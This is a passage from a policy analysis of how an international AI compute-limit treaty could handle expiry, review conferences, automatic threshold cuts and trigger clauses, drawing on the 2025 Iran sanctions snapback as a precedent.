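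Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can adjust thresholds between conferences, so a conference's failure to reach a decision on them would matter less unless the United States or China had also vetoed the adjustments. The conference could instead examine questions that the technical body can't settle, such as whether safety research has met the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the halt. The draft schedules no other meeting of all the parties that could assess this.

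Most parties might arrive at a review conference poorly informed. Article XIII allows but does not require the technical body to give them a summary of its tests on permitted models, while the United States and China receive everything the body collects. Other governments could hardly judge a proposed threshold if they had seen only what the two most powerful parties wanted them to see.

### A conference that has to decide

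The treaty could require each annual conference to set the next year's compute threshold before deciding anything else. Disputes about particular countries should go into separate texts. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the last three NPT review conferences each broke down over a single regional issue. A dispute over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could easily do the same to an AI conference. Separating the decisions makes it harder to trade concessions, as negotiators did in 1995, but it prevents an unrelated dispute from blocking a routine revision of the threshold.

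Three months before a review conference, the technical body could send every party the same report. It would cover how capable the models trained near the limit had become, how much compute earlier models had needed to reach that level, and which inspections had been refused or delayed. Developers might submit weak models for testing to make progress look slower, so the technical body would also need to train some models itself, using the best methods it knew of.

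The parties could adopt a different threshold by the treaty's normal majority, but if they fail to agree, the old one should not stay in place. If the report showed that training had become three times as efficient over the year, the limit would automatically fall from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ operations unless the conference chose another figure. In a treaty between only China and the United States, both would have to agree on any other figure.

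Under this rule, deadlock would no longer favor a state that wants a looser limit. It would not favor a more cautious state either, because the automatic cut would only keep permitted models about as capable as they had been a year before, and that state would still have to negotiate any real tightening. Both states would have reason to dispute the technical body's estimate, so the treaty would need to specify the measurement method in advance and cap the automatic cut. A party would gain nothing by staying away from the conference, since the new limit would apply to it anyway.

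## Clauses that combine an end date with permanence

An automatic cut after a failed review conference gives the compute threshold an end date, but not the treaty. Drafters can also give a treaty a short first term before it becomes permanent, let a named state or body trigger its end, or write duties that continue after the rest of the treaty has ended. The best evidence on any of these clauses comes from UN sanctions on Iran, which three European governments restored in 2025 by using a trigger.

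### Limits that expire

Suppose an AI treaty has no end date, but its compute threshold expires after two years. The treaty also sets a *fallback value*, which applies if the parties have not agreed on a new threshold by then. The fallback could be stricter or looser than the expired threshold.

The choice of fallback affects what the parties will agree to. Suppose China wants a threshold of 3 × 10²³ operations and the United States wants 3 × 10²⁴, and each judges other figures by their ratio to its own. If the fallback is 10²³, China will accept anything up to 9 × 10²³, because that is no further from its own figure than the fallback is. They would then settle between 3 × 10²³ and 9 × 10²³. If the fallback is 10²⁵, the United States will accept anything down to 9 × 10²³, and they would settle between that figure and 3 × 10²⁴. A strict fallback therefore favors the more cautious state. The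 MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency thresholds revert to the old number, which is a loose fallback and favors the less cautious state.

A fallback threshold that looks strict may only offset improvements in algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the threshold has to fall ninefold in two years to hold capability steady, so a fallback from 10²⁴ to 10²³ after two years would barely tighten the limit on capability. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, developers could use the fallback amount of compute to train models that would have needed 3.6 times the original threshold two years earlier.

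Drafters could choose a very harsh fallback, such as a ban on nearly all training, to force the parties to agree. If the talks failed anyway, a government might withdraw or cheat rather than shut down its AI industry. A fallback that the parties could tolerate for several years is safer, although it puts less pressure on them to agree.

### A trial term before permanence

A treaty could run for five years and then continue indefinitely unless a majority of its parties voted to end it. This reverses the default in Finke's five-year proposal, under which the treaty lapses if the parties cannot agree. In a 33-party agreement, 17 states would have to vote to end it.

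Such a vote protects states only from problems that most of them share. In Koremenos's model, a state with an unfair share of the gains can demand better terms because it can refuse to renew. It loses that power if ending the treaty takes 17 votes, and the leading AI state could easily be alone in wanting to end it. The trial term would add nothing to a treaty between only China and the United States, because the two can end it by agreement at any time.

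Drafters could instead let any party leave freely at the end of the first term and make withdrawal much harder afterwards. Each state would get one chance to leave freely after learning how the inspections worked. The Washington Naval Treaty did the opposite, binding its parties for about fourteen years and then letting any of them end it. One reason to put the easy exit first in an AI agreement is that algorithms improve, so a state that leaves in year ten could train a much more capable model with the same chips than one that leaves in year five.

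### Who can trigger an end

Galbraith uses the term *trigger termination* for a clause that lets someone other than the Security Council end all or part of a resolution. The drafters must decide who may activate the trigger, under what standard, and how long the termination takes. The Council used a few such clauses in the 1990s, but always gave the power to the UN Secretary-General.

| Resolution | Who may activate the trigger | Standard | Delay |
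|---|---|---|---|
| 1021 (1995), on the former Yugoslavia | The Secretary-General | Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia have signed the Dayton peace accords | A fixed period after the report |
| 1267 (1999), on the Taliban | The Secretary-General | The Taliban have handed over Osama bin Laden | None stated |
| 2231 (2015), on Iran | Any one of seven states | The state believes that another has seriously failed to perform the nuclear deal | 30 days |

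Like an end date, a trigger can persuade a doubtful state to accept a measure. It also gives its holder more influence afterwards, because the holder can threaten to use it at any time. But a delay between using the trigger and the measure ending can cause problems. Galbraith imagines a trigger that ends an authorisation to use force sixty days after a state invokes it, and the countries fighting might step up their attacks during that time. Under an AI treaty, the parties might use the sixty days to buy chips and prepare large training runs.

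Galbraith mainly worries that a single state may use its power arbitrarily. The Secretary-General has duties to the whole UN, and a majority of the Council has to win over governments with different interests. A state acting alone faces no such check, so Galbraith thinks it should have to meet a stricter standard. Resolution 2231 requires only a belief, which she considers just enough to make the clause lawful. She accepts this low standard because the Iran deal depended on it, but recommends stricter ones for most future resolutions.

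She also argues that the belief must be held in good faith. If it clearly is not, other states could treat the resolution as still in force. A weak standard therefore allows governments to disagree about whether anyone has validly used the trigger.

### Resolution 2231 and the return of sanctions

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions that the Security Council had imposed in six resolutions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The legal website Just Security explains that some of these governments feared that a permanent member would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

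Under the Iran nuclear deal, the UN Security Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief rather than on whether to restore sanctions, as *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes. After a participating state complains, the Council has thirty days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If it does not adopt one, the old sanctions return. A permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and they also return if the resolution gets fewer than nine votes. Members cannot prevent the vote by staying silent, because the Council's president must submit a draft if no member has done so within ten days.

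The resolution had an end date as well as a trigger. Security Council Report gives the date as 18 October 2025, after which the Council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme. If no state had used the trigger by then, the old sanctions would be permanently gone.

The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to use the trigger in August 2020. It claimed that it was still a participant under the resolution. A legal memo published by Just Security (2020) disputed this claim. France, Germany and the United Kingdom blocked the attempt, according to IAI, an Italian foreign policy institute. An AI treaty should specify whether a state that leaves can still use the trigger.

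#### The trigger in 2025

Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019. By September 2025 it held 48 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). In July the E3 had offered to extend the trigger once if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not accept, and on 28 August the E3 (2025) notified the Council, each country "acting individually" as a participant in the deal.

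The end date probably affected when the E3 acted. They had tolerated Iran's breaches for six years, but because the process of restoring sanctions took thirty days, they had to begin by about 18 September or lose the power to do it. An AI treaty that put an end date on a similar power could likewise push a government to use it while talks were still under way.

On 19 September the Council rejected a draft that would have continued the relief, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deadline by six months, to 18 April 2026, and their draft failed by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Adoption requires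 nine votes, so both drafts would have failed even without a veto. The E3 consider the six old resolutions to have been back in force since midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

#### Whether the sanctions really returned

Iran, Russia and China say that the trigger was never validly used and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. Opinio Juris sets out their arguments. Under the deal, a dispute had to go through a joint commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board before a complaint could reach the Council. The E3 started this procedure in 2020 but did not complete it. Iran, Russia and China also accused the E3 of acting in bad faith and of failing to deliver the trade benefits Iran had been promised.

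Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been a serious failure. The wording supports this, and RUSI's *Snapback* concludes that the E3 were fully within their rights. The argument about the unfinished procedure is harder to dismiss, because the deal is an annex to the resolution. The E3 had also once made that argument themselves, when they rejected Iran's reasons for reducing its compliance. International courts have been cautious about accepting that a state that breaches an agreement loses its rights under it.

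No court has settled the question, and the two sides now act on different views of the law. In March 2026 the Security Council voted 11 to 2 to hold a meeting on Iran despite objections from Russia and China, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. But the committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop its work.

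By September 2026 the committee still had no chair, and Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 Council members voted for it. Most Council members considered the sanctions restored by the trigger, but it could not make Russia and China help enforce them.

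The Iran trigger ended sanctions relief and brought restrictions back. A trigger that ended an AI treaty would do the reverse and free every party from the compute threshold. If the leading state could activate it alone by claiming to believe that a rival had cheated, that state could easily leave the treaty and blame the rival. A safer trigger would require both a complaint from a party and a finding by the technical body, and would lower the threshold or expand inspections instead of ending the treaty. The treaty should put any steps that come before the trigger in the same article, so that nobody can argue later about whether they were compulsory.

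### Duties that outlast the treaty

Drafters can name duties that will continue after the treaty ends and say for how long. In an AI treaty, the most useful duties to continue would be admitting inspectors and announcing large training runs in advance.

The treaty could require each party, for two years after it lapses, to give four months' notice of any training run above the old threshold. In the earlier example, a state that had built its data centre in advance finished its first large model four months before an unprepared rival. Under the notice requirement, both could give notice on the day the treaty lapsed, and the rival could build its data centre during the notice period, so they would start their runs together. Building early would give neither state a lead, so both would have less reason to prepare for the end date.

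A duty that outlasts the agreement works only if states comply and others can check that they do. Inspectors would need a mandate and a budget that lasted as long as the duty. The clause should cover both withdrawal and expiry, or a state could avoid the duty by choosing the exit that the clause left out. A leading state would probably accept a duty to give notice more readily than the MIRI draft's duty to surrender chips, because giving notice would delay its training runs but not prevent them.

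Drafters could also put these duties in a separate treaty. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep announcing missile launches under a 1988 agreement. But keeping a duty legally in force does not guarantee that inspectors will get access. Iran's basic inspection duties come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not depend on the 2015 deal. Even so, UN inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

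### Five clauses in four situations

The table compares five duration clauses for an agreement among 33 parties. The leading state is either China or the United States, and both must consent to any negotiated change to the threshold. Any party may withdraw on 12 months' notice. Under automatic continuation, one party can end the treaty for everyone by objecting a year before the end date.

The combination is a treaty with no end date and a threshold that falls to a third of its level each year unless the parties agree on another figure. For two years after withdrawing, a state must announce large training runs.

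E marks an entry supported by a case in which states faced a similar choice, and R marks an entry based on reasoning. None of the cases concerns AI.

| Clause | The limit is too loose | The limit is too strict | The leading state wants out | The parties are deadlocked at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term, mutual consent | A cautious state can demand a lower limit only by threatening to end the treaty. R | A state can demand a higher limit as the price of extending. E: Bosnia missions, 2002 | It refuses to extend. E: North Korea monitors, 2024 | The treaty ends. E: Syria investigators, 2017 |
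| Fixed term, majority extension | The treaty can continue, but the leader can block a lower limit. R | States that want a higher limit need enough votes to block the extension. R | It loses the vote and has to withdraw. R | A majority can extend without the rest. E: Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 |
| Automatic continuation | The old limit carries over into the next term. R | Any state can threaten to object unless the limit rises. R | Its objection ends the treaty for everyone. E: Japan, 1934 | The treaty continues if nobody objects. R |
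| Indefinite duration with amendment | The leader can block or delay a lower limit. E: shipping emissions rules, 2025–26 | A cautious state can keep the limit in place. E: Iraq sanctions, 1990s | It withdraws openly. E: Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002 | There is no deadline, and a failed review changes nothing. E: Non-Proliferation Treaty, 2026 |
| Combination | The limit falls each year without a vote. R | The limit keeps falling unless both leading states agree to stop it. R | It withdraws and has to announce large runs afterwards. R | The fallback applies. E: Iran sanctions, 2025, though Russia and China dispute it |

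#### Deadlock under a fixed term with mutual consent

Suppose the treaty's threshold has been 10²⁴ operations for five years. The United States will extend the treaty only at 10²⁵, and China only at 3 × 10²³. Each would prefer the other's figure to no limit, but each expects the other to give way. If neither does so by the last day, the treaty lapses and no limit remains.

The Syrian case shows that a measure can end like this even when most governments want more time, since Russia vetoed even a thirty-day extension. The case is weaker evidence that states would let a treaty lapse by mistake, because Russia had reasons to want the investigators gone. Under the combination, the same deadlock would lower the threshold to about 3 × 10²³. That is close to what China wanted, so the United States would have to offer something for a higher figure or give notice of withdrawal.

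#### A limit that is too strict under the combination

If safety methods improved twice as fast as algorithms, the threshold should double each year, from 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁴ after two years. The automatic cuts would instead lower it to about 10²³, making it roughly 36 times stricter than necessary.

China could refuse to raise it, perhaps because it doubted the safety research or because the cuts hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. Each cut would give the United States more to gain from leaving, and in the earlier cost model it would withdraw once that gain exceeded the loss. The rule, which is meant to protect the treaty from deadlock, could therefore drive out the treaty's most important member.

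Drafters could reduce this risk by allowing no more than two automatic cuts in a row, or by requiring a vote to lower the threshold below a set minimum. With a minimum of 3 × 10²³, the threshold in this example would still be 13 times too strict after two years, but it would stop falling. If safety research went badly instead, a threshold held at that minimum would in effect loosen again as algorithms improved, and the United States could block a lower threshold.
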